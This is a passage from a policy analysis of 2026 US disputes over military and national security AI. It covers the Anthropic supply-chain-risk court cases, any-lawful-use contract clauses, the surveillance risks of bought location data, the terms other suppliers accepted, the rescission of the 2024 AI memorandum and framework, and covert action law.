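In the California case, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. The first statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also noted that the government's explanation kept changing. On March 17 Michael swore that the company might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic had submitted evidence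 that it could not do this, he wrote only about the risk of a harmful update. Lin rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to buy AI from another supplier.

The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the definition covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system. The majority took that word to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. They therefore considered Anthropic's reasons for its actions irrelevant.

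Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks "that the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On that wording, the Pentagon's own reading of the contract is enough to establish the risk. Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon considered unreasonable would become a risk. She thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception.

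The different definitions explain part of the disagreement between the courts, but the judges also differed over how far to defer to the executive. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on national security but searched its files for evidence that the stated reason was false. The D.C. Circuit majority gave the Pentagon's assessment more weight. In April, the same court had refused to suspend the designation after weighing the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict".

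On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the judges would probably agree to, because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. There was no sign of a decision by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

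Neither court had to decide whether the uses Anthropic refused would be lawful.

### How the clause leaves the decision to government lawyers

An any-lawful-use clause mainly removes any limit stricter than the law. It seems to add little else, because the government must obey the law whatever its contracts say. When the law is unclear, the government's lawyers decide where the limit lies, often in secret. Under the legally available standard, they would need only a plausible argument to approve a use. They can also change their minds later without changing the contract or telling the company.

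Analysis of commercially bought data shows how this could work. Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency is looking for people who have met suspected foreign spies. It buys a year of location records for a million phones in an American city from a data broker. The records contain no names, but a model can infer who owns each phone from where the phone is at night. It can then reconstruct the owners' movements, including visits to doctors, churches and political meetings.

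The agency's lawyer would start with the Fourth Amendment. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. The court expressly did not address collection for national security. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read Carpenter as requiring a warrant for data it bought. The argument for this reading is that the broker sells willingly and any company could buy the same records. The counterargument is that the court was worried about how much such records reveal, and buying them doesn't change that. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

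Federal law restricts when phone and internet companies can give customer records to the government, but it does not cover most data brokers. In April 2024 the House passed a bill that would have required the government to get a court order before buying such records from brokers, but the Senate never voted on it.

The Pentagon's intelligence rules treat information that anyone can buy as publicly available, but they still require a proper purpose and limit how the agency keeps information about Americans. Searching for spies gives the agency a purpose. Krass's test, whether the collection is focused enough to be reasonable, is harder to pass when the data covers a million phones. A cautious lawyer might therefore say no, or ask the agency to narrow the purchase first. Another lawyer could reason that the agency has bought the data lawfully and that no rule specifically forbids analyzing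 it by machine.

Under an any-lawful-use clause, the second lawyer's approval is enough. Anthropic's limit would rule out the project if it amounted to mass surveillance of Americans. Tracking a million of them probably qualifies, even if the Fourth Amendment allows it, but the agency might read "mass surveillance" more narrowly than the company does.

The two sides may have been arguing about something close to this example. The Information published a memo in which Amodei told employees that, late in the talks, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analyzing data acquired in bulk. The memo gives only Anthropic's side, and Amodei wrote it in anger on the day the talks collapsed.

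### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument is that the president and Congress should decide how the military fights and what the law forbids, because voters elected them and not Anthropic's executives. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, a commander might have to work out which company's software was permitted for which part of a mission. Anthropic's supporters might also hate the next company's prohibitions, such as a refusal to help defend a particular ally.

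Michael's complaints were more specific. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive, talking to another military software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it. But an officer planning a raid could reasonably worry about depending on a supplier that might object.

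*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a narrower case for the Pentagon. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But Thayer objects to a supplier selling the military an essential tool and then keeping control over lawful uses of it.

Two of the D.C. Circuit judges were also troubled by the technology itself. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Deeks uses the black box metaphor to argue for more oversight of the government, but at the hearing it became a reason for the government to distrust Anthropic. In the California case, however, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier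 in this respect than any other such model.

Anthropic defended its limit on weapons by saying that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. In defense of the limit on surveillance, Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Congress and the courts wrote the present rules when watching a whole city would have taken an impossible number of analysts. Anthropic also feared that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user had intended. Amodei told Michael that the limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and were not meant to second-guess military expertise. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

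The democratic argument is strong against a company that wants to approve individual operations. It is much weaker in the bought-data example, where Congress has not decided the question and an unelected lawyer would decide it in secret. It is also a better argument for refusing to buy Claude than for punishing Anthropic.

Anthropic's strongest argument is about reliability, since developers usually know more than their customers about how a model fails. However, a limit based on reliability should end once a model passes demanding tests, and the Pentagon has its own process for testing autonomous weapons. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", which is a good reason for a company to decline a contract but gives it no special claim to set military policy.

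### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic, and it has published more about its terms than most suppliers have. The contract allows use for all lawful purposes but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve each target, so this restriction prohibits less than it may seem to. OpenAI said the contract refers to these rules as they stood when it signed, which would keep a later, looser directive from weakening the restriction.

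After criticism, OpenAI announced additional language in early March that rules out the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a further agreement before using the service. These terms address the bought-data example and go further than a bare any-lawful-use clause. But the agency in the example is looking for foreign spies, and its lawyer could still argue that any tracking of Americans is incidental.

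OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its safety software, and involve engineers and safety researchers with security clearances. The software could block some requests, which is more than Anthropic could do. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in the memo to employees. The published terms give OpenAI's lawyers no part in deciding whether a use is lawful, and the safety software cannot determine from a list of coordinates whether the agency needed a warrant for it.

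In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, for work on its classified networks. Under Hegseth's January order, these contracts should contain the any-lawful-use clause. The Information had reported in April that under Google's terms, its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. If the report is accurate, Google has little means of enforcing its expectations about surveillance and weapons.

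### What a supplier can see and refuse

Anthropic could see almost nothing of how the military used Claude. Lin found that the company could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic does not receive the scores and the software cannot block anything. The two limits were, in her words, "purely contractual". Anthropic would have learned of a violation only if somebody told it, and most of the people who knew would have had security clearances that barred them from doing so.

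Anthropic had the most power to refuse before it signed its contract with the Pentagon. A developer decides how to train a model and whether to sell it, and can publish tests that show where the model fails. It could also train the next version to turn down certain tasks, though the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and might notice and reject the change. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes such refusals riskier, because the Pentagon may exclude a supplier for being willing to build in its own limits. Anthropic told the court that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

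The punishment may be narrower than Hegseth's first announcement suggested. The Justice Department told Lin that the designation under the first statute would not stop military contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even from using it to write software for a Pentagon system, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Even so, Anthropic expected the measures to cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue without Lin's injunction. Few smaller companies could risk such a loss or pay for two federal lawsuits.

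A supplier's bargaining power also depends on how badly the government needs its product. In April, a few weeks after the designation, Anthropic was discussing its new Mythos model with senior White House officials, and news outlets reported that the NSA was already using it. The May agreements weaken Anthropic's position because the Pentagon can turn to eight other companies. Hegseth made the same point to Amodei in February, saying that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. One company's refusal can therefore delay or publicize a use of AI, but it will prevent that use only if the other companies refuse too.

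Trump's June 2026 memorandum makes the chain of command responsible for military AI. Suppliers are outside that chain, so they have little say after they sign a contract. Under the memorandum and Hegseth's order on contracts, a company with doubts about a lawful use must raise them during negotiations, before it knows what the military will ask the model to do. After that, the government's own lawyers are best placed to object, but Hegseth had replaced the most senior military lawyers before the memorandum was issued.

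## The 2024 AI memorandum and the 2026 memorandum that replaced it

On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its "associated guidance". The rescinded documents are still the most detailed public, government-wide rules on the subject, and they were the obvious place for the kind of interagency review that Deeks recommends.

President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on October 24, 2024. It gave agencies dozens of tasks, from recruiting engineers to testing commercial models for nuclear and biological risks. Most of the rules on agencies' own use of AI were in a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The framework applied to AI that was part of a national security system, meaning a computer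 system that handles classified information or directly supports military or intelligence work. It did not apply to the Executive Office of the President, which includes the NSC staff, and it created no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

### Prohibited uses

The framework prohibited agencies from using AI for nine purposes. Some of the prohibitions were firm. Agencies could not use AI to target or track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to infer a person's religion, race or politics solely from biometric data such as a face scan. They could not let AI make the final decision on someone's immigration status. They also could not remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

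Other prohibitions had exceptions. An agency could use AI to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, but only if it had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. It could circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI if it warned readers of this. It could infer people's emotions for a lawful and justified reason, such as the health of employees who had consented.

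The last two prohibitions added little to existing law. Agencies could not "unlawfully" suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer, or "unlawfully" disadvantage people because of their race, sex, religion or similar traits. To learn what these rules prohibited, an official had to ask a lawyer what was already illegal, much as under an any-lawful-use clause.

The framework's list of prohibited uses did not include autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, the two uses that Anthropic later refused. It left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09. It had no general prohibition on mass surveillance, only a ban on tracking people "solely" for exercising their rights, which would not have covered an agency that tracked a million phones to look for spies.

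### High-impact uses

A use that the framework allowed might still be high-impact, which meant that the agency needed extra safeguards. The test was whether the AI's output served as a "principal basis" for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, rights or safety. The framework presumed that a use met this test if AI controlled or significantly influenced certain activities, including:

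- identifying or tracking people in real time from biometric data alone, for military or police action;
- classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, if this could affect the person's safety, liberty, job or immigration status;
- determining someone's immigration status;
- designing or handling sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that could unintentionally become usable as weapons;
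- operating malicious software that can, without human oversight, rewrite code in risky ways, spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure;
- producing and circulating finished intelligence analysis with AI alone.

The list covered much of what worries Deeks, including flagging people for detention and at least some of the autonomous cyber tools that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. It would probably also have covered the search through bought phone records, because that search was meant to identify possible contacts of foreign spies.

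Software that scans drone footage for targets, such as Maven, was harder to classify. It can fall outside Directive 3000.09, and it was on the framework's list only if it identified people by their biometrics or labelled them as threats. Someone at the agency would have had to decide whether its suggestions were a "principal basis" for a strike, and an official who wanted to avoid the paperwork could have argued that the analysts' judgment was the real basis.

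Each agency made that decision for itself. Department heads could add categories to both lists but had to publish unclassified versions of their additions.

### The safeguards and the waivers

Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to write a risk and impact assessment that stated what the system was for, showed that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and described how the system might fail. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

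The assessment also covered training data, which Deeks fears government lawyers may be unable to examine. An agency that could not see the data had to get an adequate description of it from the supplier, including its general origin, which would have given the agency's lawyers some information to review. But the agency had to assess only whether the data was reliable and suited to the task, not whether the supplier had collected it lawfully.

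The agency then had to test the system in realistic conditions and, "to the extent practicable", have it evaluated by someone not directly involved in developing it. That person could work for the same agency. Operators needed training in the system's limits, and the agency had to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. It also had to make clear who was accountable for decisions based on AI, monitor the system in use and review it periodically.

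Some uses, including those that could harm the country's reputation or foreign policy interests, had to go to the agency's senior leaders. Unlike the 2012 cyber directive, which sent such cases to the president, the framework left the decision to the agency that wanted to use the AI.

The framework gave federal employees protections that it did not give other people. If AI contributed to a decision to fire a military analyst or revoke their security clearance, the agency had to tell the analyst, where the law allowed, and offer a human review of any appeal where practicable. A traveler whom similar software had labeled a suspected terrorist had no such rights under the framework. Telling the traveler might have revealed an investigation, but without notice, the person with the most reason to challenge a mistake might never learn of it.

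A waiver let an agency skip one or more of these safeguards for a particular system, but the prohibitions had no waiver process. The chief AI officer, who oversaw AI across the agency, granted waivers and could not delegate that power. The officer had to find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, seriously obstruct critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. A waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed by the officer. The officer had to report it to agency leaders immediately, and to the department head and the National Security Advisor within three days.

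This arrangement left a record with a name on it, which the Lawyers Group's non-papers never did. Its weakness was that under the framework the chief AI officer had to both manage the risks of AI and remove barriers to its use, and a safeguard that delays a project can look like a barrier.

### What lawyers and civil liberties officers had to do

Lawyers had fewer duties under the framework than civil liberties and privacy officers, who protect individual rights within an agency:

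| Stage | Lawyers | Civil liberties and privacy officers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Justice Department to write guidance on constitutional questions raised by the intelligence agencies' use of AI | Advice to agency leaders on risks |
| AI governance board | A seat for a senior legal official | A seat for a senior official |
| Safeguards for a high-impact use | No required review | No required review |
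| Waivers | No required part | Consultation by the chief AI officer, who could consult "other relevant agency officials" instead |
| Misuse and complaints | No required part | Reports of misuse to agency leaders and, as appropriate, the National Security Advisor |
| Annual reports | No required part | Report on oversight work, plus a list of all waivers |

Agencies had to decide who would assess the risks of AI, including legal risks, and a cautious general counsel could have insisted on reviewing every high-impact use. But the framework did not require that review, although Directive 3000.09 requires one for weapons. An agency that wanted to use software to put names on a terrorist watchlist had to test the software and train its staff, but no White House rule required it to ask a lawyer whether that particular use was legal.

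The lawyers' best opportunity to act as a check was their seat on the governance board. The chief AI officer or a designated official chaired the board, whose members also represented technology, cybersecurity, data, acquisition, budget and the agency's main mission. The board received the independent evaluations and was to continually monitor whether AI was working as intended. The framework did not specify how the board should vote, or whether one member's legal objection could stop a project.

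The Justice Department's guidance might have had more influence, because it would have applied to many projects at once. The 2024 memorandum required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to take account of it when they revised their own rules. They also had to consider models trained on Americans' personal information or on commercially available data, and possible conflicts with international law. These issues are close to those in the bought-data example, and the Justice Department would have addressed them before an agency wanted a particular answer.

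Civil liberties officers had to describe every waiver in the annual reports that a 2007 law already required them to send to congressional committees, subject to the protection of intelligence sources. The Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and other departments also had to publish the number of waivers each year. The inventory of high-impact uses, which listed each system's purpose, benefits and risks, went to the National Security Advisor, and the framework did not require anyone to publish it.

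### No approval from outside the agency

The 2024 system involved several interagency bodies but did not require any of them to approve individual high-impact uses. The NSC's Deputies Committee approved the framework and any changes to it. The National Security Advisor held a meeting at least once a year to make the departments' guidance more consistent. The AI National Security Coordination Group brought together the chief AI officers of 11 agencies, including the Pentagon, State, Justice and the CIA, to "consider ways to harmonize policies" on buying, testing and using AI. Its members were technology officials, and the memorandum gave it no power over individual projects.

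Biden's rules for drone strikes were much stricter in this respect, because lawyers from several departments reviewed each proposed target. Those lawyers might have asked about software that suggested a target, but only as part of reviewing the strike. An agency did not need any other department's agreement to use the same software to put people under surveillance or stop them at a border.

The National Security Advisor received the waivers and inventories and could presumably have raised concerns about them with the deputies. That depended on someone in the White House reading the reports and deciding to act, usually after the agency had already made its choice.

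Leaving decisions to the agencies was practical, because the Pentagon's hundreds of AI projects alone would have overwhelmed a committee that also had to deal with wars and sanctions. But the framework had already separated high-impact uses from the rest, and it could have sent some of those to outside lawyers. Instead, it was a system of internal management with good records, under which agencies could follow every step and still use AI in ways that the State or Justice Department considered unlawful.

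### What agencies did before the rescission

Biden left office less than three months after signing the memorandum, so the system was in force mostly under Trump. On his first day back, Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the memorandum, but he left the memorandum itself in force for another sixteen months. Only the early deadlines fell during Biden's term. The Coordination Group was due by early December 2024, and the chief AI officers and governance boards by late December. The safeguards for high-impact uses did not become mandatory until April 2025.

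The Department of Homeland Security acted early, issuing a directive in January 2025 that listed prohibited uses and set governance requirements, as FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* reported. According to CDO Magazine, the directive covered all of the department's AI, including AI in national security systems and in its intelligence offices. It prohibited unlawful or improper large-scale surveillance, which the White House's list did not mention. It also prohibited sharing the department's data or AI outputs with outsiders for uses that the law or department policy forbade.

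That directive also raises a question about how much Trump rescinded in 2026. "Associated guidance" clearly includes the framework, which Biden's memorandum had ordered, but it is less clear whether it includes rules departments had written for themselves. The new memorandum tells agencies to update "all relevant policies and guidance", which suggests their own rules stay in force until the agencies update them.

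### What the 2026 memorandum orders

The 2026 memorandum is much shorter and focuses mainly on speed. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described two aims: using advanced AI faster and better protecting it from foreign theft and manipulation. The White House blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and organized its policy around four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

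Adoption requires agencies to look for missions where AI would help and to remove unnecessary barriers to using it. They must also make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Adaptation means using commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and building or customizing systems internally where commercial products are unsuitable. Agencies should share these systems where possible so that one system can support several missions.

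Assurance covers both testing and suppliers. Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, all terms the memorandum defines. Controllability, for example, is the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. Companies must not be able to disable or materially change a system without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

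The accountability pillar contains most of what remains of the earlier protections. Agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Their use of AI must respect constitutional protections and privacy laws. Commanders, directors and agency heads are responsible for ensuring this at every level.

But the memorandum gives those people few specific duties that anyone could check. It does not require a risk assessment for a dangerous use or consultation with a civil liberties officer. Nobody has to send the White House a list of the riskiest systems. The only waiver process lets an agency keep working with a supplier that has broken the policies. An agency head can restore the missing steps, but can also leave them out without breaking any rule in the memorandum.

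The ban on unlawful surveillance also depends on lawyers' judgment of what is lawful. If an agency's general counsel decides that buying and analyzing a million people's location records is lawful and the agency head authorizes it, the ban does not apply. Yet the memorandum does not mention legal review. It lists the Attorney General as a recipient but assigns the office no task by name, and it drops the earlier order for Justice Department guidance on constitutional questions. It also does not mention international law, except to the extent that "applicable laws" includes it.

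Some of the remaining provisions might improve oversight indirectly. The Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Secretary had 120 days to create a curriculum that teaches staff what AI can and cannot do, which could reduce the ignorance that officials admitted to the National Security Commission on AI. A joint strategy for "AI risk management and assurance" was due by the same deadline. Its stated purpose is to protect critical AI systems through basic security practices, not to protect people from the government's use of those systems, although its title resembles the framework's.

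### A possible replacement based on civilian rules

Section 3(c) of the 2026 memorandum is the most likely source of new safeguards. It orders a governance policy for AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, within 90 days. The policy should be as consistent as is appropriate with the rules for other government systems, such as M-25-21.

M-25-21 is guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) dates it to April 3, 2025, and summarizes it as an instruction to promote innovation, governance and public trust while removing bureaucratic barriers. M-25-21 replaced Biden's guidance for civilian systems but kept much of the structure. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that it retained chief AI officers, governance boards and inventories of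 AI uses. At least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024.

The civilian guidance also has a category of high-impact AI. It covers AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. The 2024 framework also used the phrase "principal basis", but it counted risks to national security and international norms as well. An autonomous cyber tool that might start a conflict fits the framework's definition more easily than the civilian one, because the people it endangers may be impossible to identify in advance.

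M-25-21 requires agencies that use high-impact AI to monitor its effects, train the people who oversee it and ensure that they can intervene. Agencies must also offer remedies or appeals to people affected by the AI's decisions, and must stop or pause the use of any system that does not meet the minimum requirements. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* adds that agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year and publicly report each waiver with a justification.

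On paper, these civilian rules are more open than the 2024 framework, which required agencies to publish only the number of waivers. They also let ordinary people appeal, which the framework allowed only for federal employees. If OMB applied them unchanged to national security systems, it would restore much of what Trump rescinded. But M-25-21 has no counterpart to the framework's nine prohibitions, and secrecy would be a good reason to leave out its openness provisions. For example, people cannot appeal their place on a watchlist if they don't know they are on it. The phrase "to the extent appropriate" leaves such choices to whoever writes the policy.

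OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems write these rules. Trump re-established the committee in a separate memorandum, and HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* calls it the main governing body for the cybersecurity of national security systems. The 2026 AI memorandum requires the two bodies to coordinate with the president's science and technology adviser and consult the relevant intelligence agencies, but not to consult the Justice Department, the State Department or any civil liberties office. A cybersecurity committee may write good rules for keeping intruders out of a model but have much less to contribute on whether an agency may lawfully use the model to choose whom to detain.

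### What has appeared since June 2026

The governance policy was due on September 3, 2026, but OMB and the committee do not appear to have published it by early December. They may have missed the deadline or issued the policy without making it public, since section 3(c) does not require publication. Either way, outsiders cannot tell whether it provides for legal review. The framework lost its force on the day Trump signed the new memorandum, so agencies may have had no government-wide list of prohibited uses in national security systems for at least some of the time since then.

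A classified annex was due on the same day. Biden's memorandum also had one. Because such annexes are classified, the public may not learn whether their rules are strict or loose.

The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI, which two White House officials were to review before publication "where appropriate". It is not clear whether the agencies have finished them. In October NSA (2026) and other government bodies released advice on preparing for and managing incidents involving "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, but this seems to be a separate project. Good testing methods would help a lawyer who needs to know how often a system misidentifies people, but they would not settle what error rate the law allows, and the order for them does not cover that question.

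Homeland Security's revised AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, is a more concrete sign of what agencies may do with their own rules. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, found it mostly similar to the 2025 version. It still prohibits improper large-scale surveillance, but the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement, including the prohibitions.

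Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the officer can grant such a waiver with no time limit, without a separate check by the department's privacy and civil rights staff, and without telling Congress or the public. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he told Wilkinson. The 2024 framework required a time limit on waivers and notice to the White House, and allowed waivers only for safeguards.

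A waiver must still be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center doubts that this will restrain a chief AI officer who is determined to find a justification. The condition also weakened for national security systems when Trump removed the framework, because a waiver no longer has to respect the framework's prohibitions. The new governance policy may set limits of its own, but a waiver under a secret policy would be hard for an outsider to challenge.

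In September, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of the department, awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal behavior before it happens. The agency said it would check any AI used under the contract against the directive. An official might want a waiver for this kind of project, but Wilkinson did not report that anyone had requested one, and the project may not count as a national security system.

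The revision also narrowed the chief privacy officer's role. The officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, but now only has to ensure that it "complies" with them. Before the change, the officer could object to a lawful system that left people with less privacy in practice, but the officer's review now nearly duplicates the lawyer's.

Bowman raised another problem that affects more than one department. The revised directive encourages offices to share AI models and code, so one office may adopt a system that another reviewed for a different purpose. The privacy analysis that justified the first use might not justify the second. The 2026 memorandum encourages sharing on a larger scale, through exchanges for data and models across the national security agencies. A lawyer may approve software for finding smugglers' boats at sea and never learn that another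 agency uses it to follow people on land.

### How specialists read the change

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called the new memorandum a "decisive shift" from cautious governance to rapid adoption. That fairly describes its emphasis but understates how much Biden's memorandum also promoted faster adoption. In it, Biden warned that the United States risked falling behind its competitors, told agencies to speed up the approval of AI for national security systems, and asked the Coordination Group to consider a faster way to buy it.

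Nguyen and Horowitz give separate assessments in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz sees more continuity than change between the two memorandums. He relies mainly on the principle that commanders remain responsible for how the military uses AI, which experts from both parties have long supported. The 2024 framework also required a "responsible human chain of command". But Horowitz doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out its own policy. Accountability works only if those who enforce the rules respect other institutions' power to check them.

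Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government is learning to depend on technology it did not build and cannot replace. Nguyen also thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as requirements that go together. The Biden administration had sent the most advanced models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian standards body, for voluntary testing. The new approach moves testing into the national security agencies and makes reliability a condition of the contract.

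The 2024 text complicates that contrast. It explicitly excluded the civilian institute from judging whether AI was suitable for the government's own national security work, and left that job to the agencies that wanted to use it. It also ordered classified testing by the NSA and the Department of Energy. The new part is the plan for common testing methods and a dedicated test range, which could make an agency's evaluation more rigorous. But the people in charge of the testing would still work for the organizations that want the systems.

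The most critical reading is from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that Trump removed a framework of concrete steps without an equivalent replacement. The memorandum tells agencies to respect rights but gives them little information on how. Judging by the published text, EPIC is right. Horowitz is also right that the two presidents endorsed similar principles, but the prohibitions, written assessments and three-day notices made those principles something an inspector could check. EPIC could still prove too pessimistic if the policy under section 3(c) restores those steps and agencies follow them.

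EPIC also objects to the memorandum's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". Constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens in the United States. The wording does not remove anyone's rights, because the same passage requires respect for the Constitution. But an agency that followed the wording literally might write internal rules that protect citizens' phone records and leave out those of permanent residents.

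Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress to be more involved. Nguyen points out that the memorandum prohibits unlawful surveillance without settling whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is unlawful. He thinks Congress should decide, and should put the surveillance ban, accountability rules and money for independent testing into the annual defense and intelligence bills. Trump was able to rescind the 2024 system with a single sentence because Biden had created it by memorandum, and a future president could rescind the 2026 version the same way.

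## Covert action: presidential approval and notice to Congress

The basic rules for covert action are in a statute, while presidents have rewritten the rules for AI, drone strikes and cyber operations by signing memorandums. Covert actions, such as secretly arming rebels, are attempts to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. The president must approve each one in writing and normally has to tell Congress before it starts. Deeks wants a similar law for the government's riskiest uses of AI.

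### From the Church Committee to Iran-Contra

In the early Cold War, officials often kept the president's role in covert actions off paper so that he could deny it. Congress began to change this in 1974, when it barred the CIA from spending money on a covert action unless the president found it important to national security and reported it to congressional committees. The next year, a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro, and could not establish whether any president had ordered them. Both houses then set up permanent intelligence committees.

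The Iran-Contra scandal exposed gaps in these rules. In 1985, Reagan administration officials arranged secret arms sales to Iran, hoping to help free Americans held by Hezbollah in Lebanon. Oliver North, an NSC official, later diverted some of the proceeds to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Hathaway calls this diversion a clear violation of domestic and international law.

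A shipment of missiles reached Iran in November 1985, before President Reagan had signed a finding, the written determination that a covert action is necessary. The CIA's general counsel, Stanley Sporkin, then drafted one to approve the agency's part retroactively. Reagan signed another finding on January 17, 1986, and did not tell the intelligence committees. Several months later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the CIA director agreed to notify the Senate committee before the United States first supplied "significant military equipment" in an ongoing operation. Congress learned about the missiles for Iran only after a Lebanese publication broke the story in November 1986.

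Most of the government's lawyers knew no more than Congress did. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, believes that only the lawyers for the CIA and the NSC knew about the plans. Nobody had shown them to OLC, so it could not object. Charles Cooper, the head of OLC, said he first suspected something was wrong at a meeting where senior officials were embellishing a cover story.

A commission that Reagan appointed found that officials had made little effort to face the legal restrictions. On its recommendation, he created the post of NSC legal adviser in 1987 and kept it outside the White House Counsel's Office to protect it from political pressure. The Trump administration ended that separation in 2025.

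### What the statute requires

Congress rewrote the law in 1991. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must determine that an action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must also meet several conditions:

- It must be in writing. In an emergency the president may decide first, but officials must record the decision at once and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours.
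- Apart from that exception, it cannot approve anything that has already happened.
- It must name every agency that will take a significant part, and state whether outsiders, such as a foreign government, will too.
- It cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or a federal statute.

Another section of the law prohibits agencies from spending money on a covert action without a finding.

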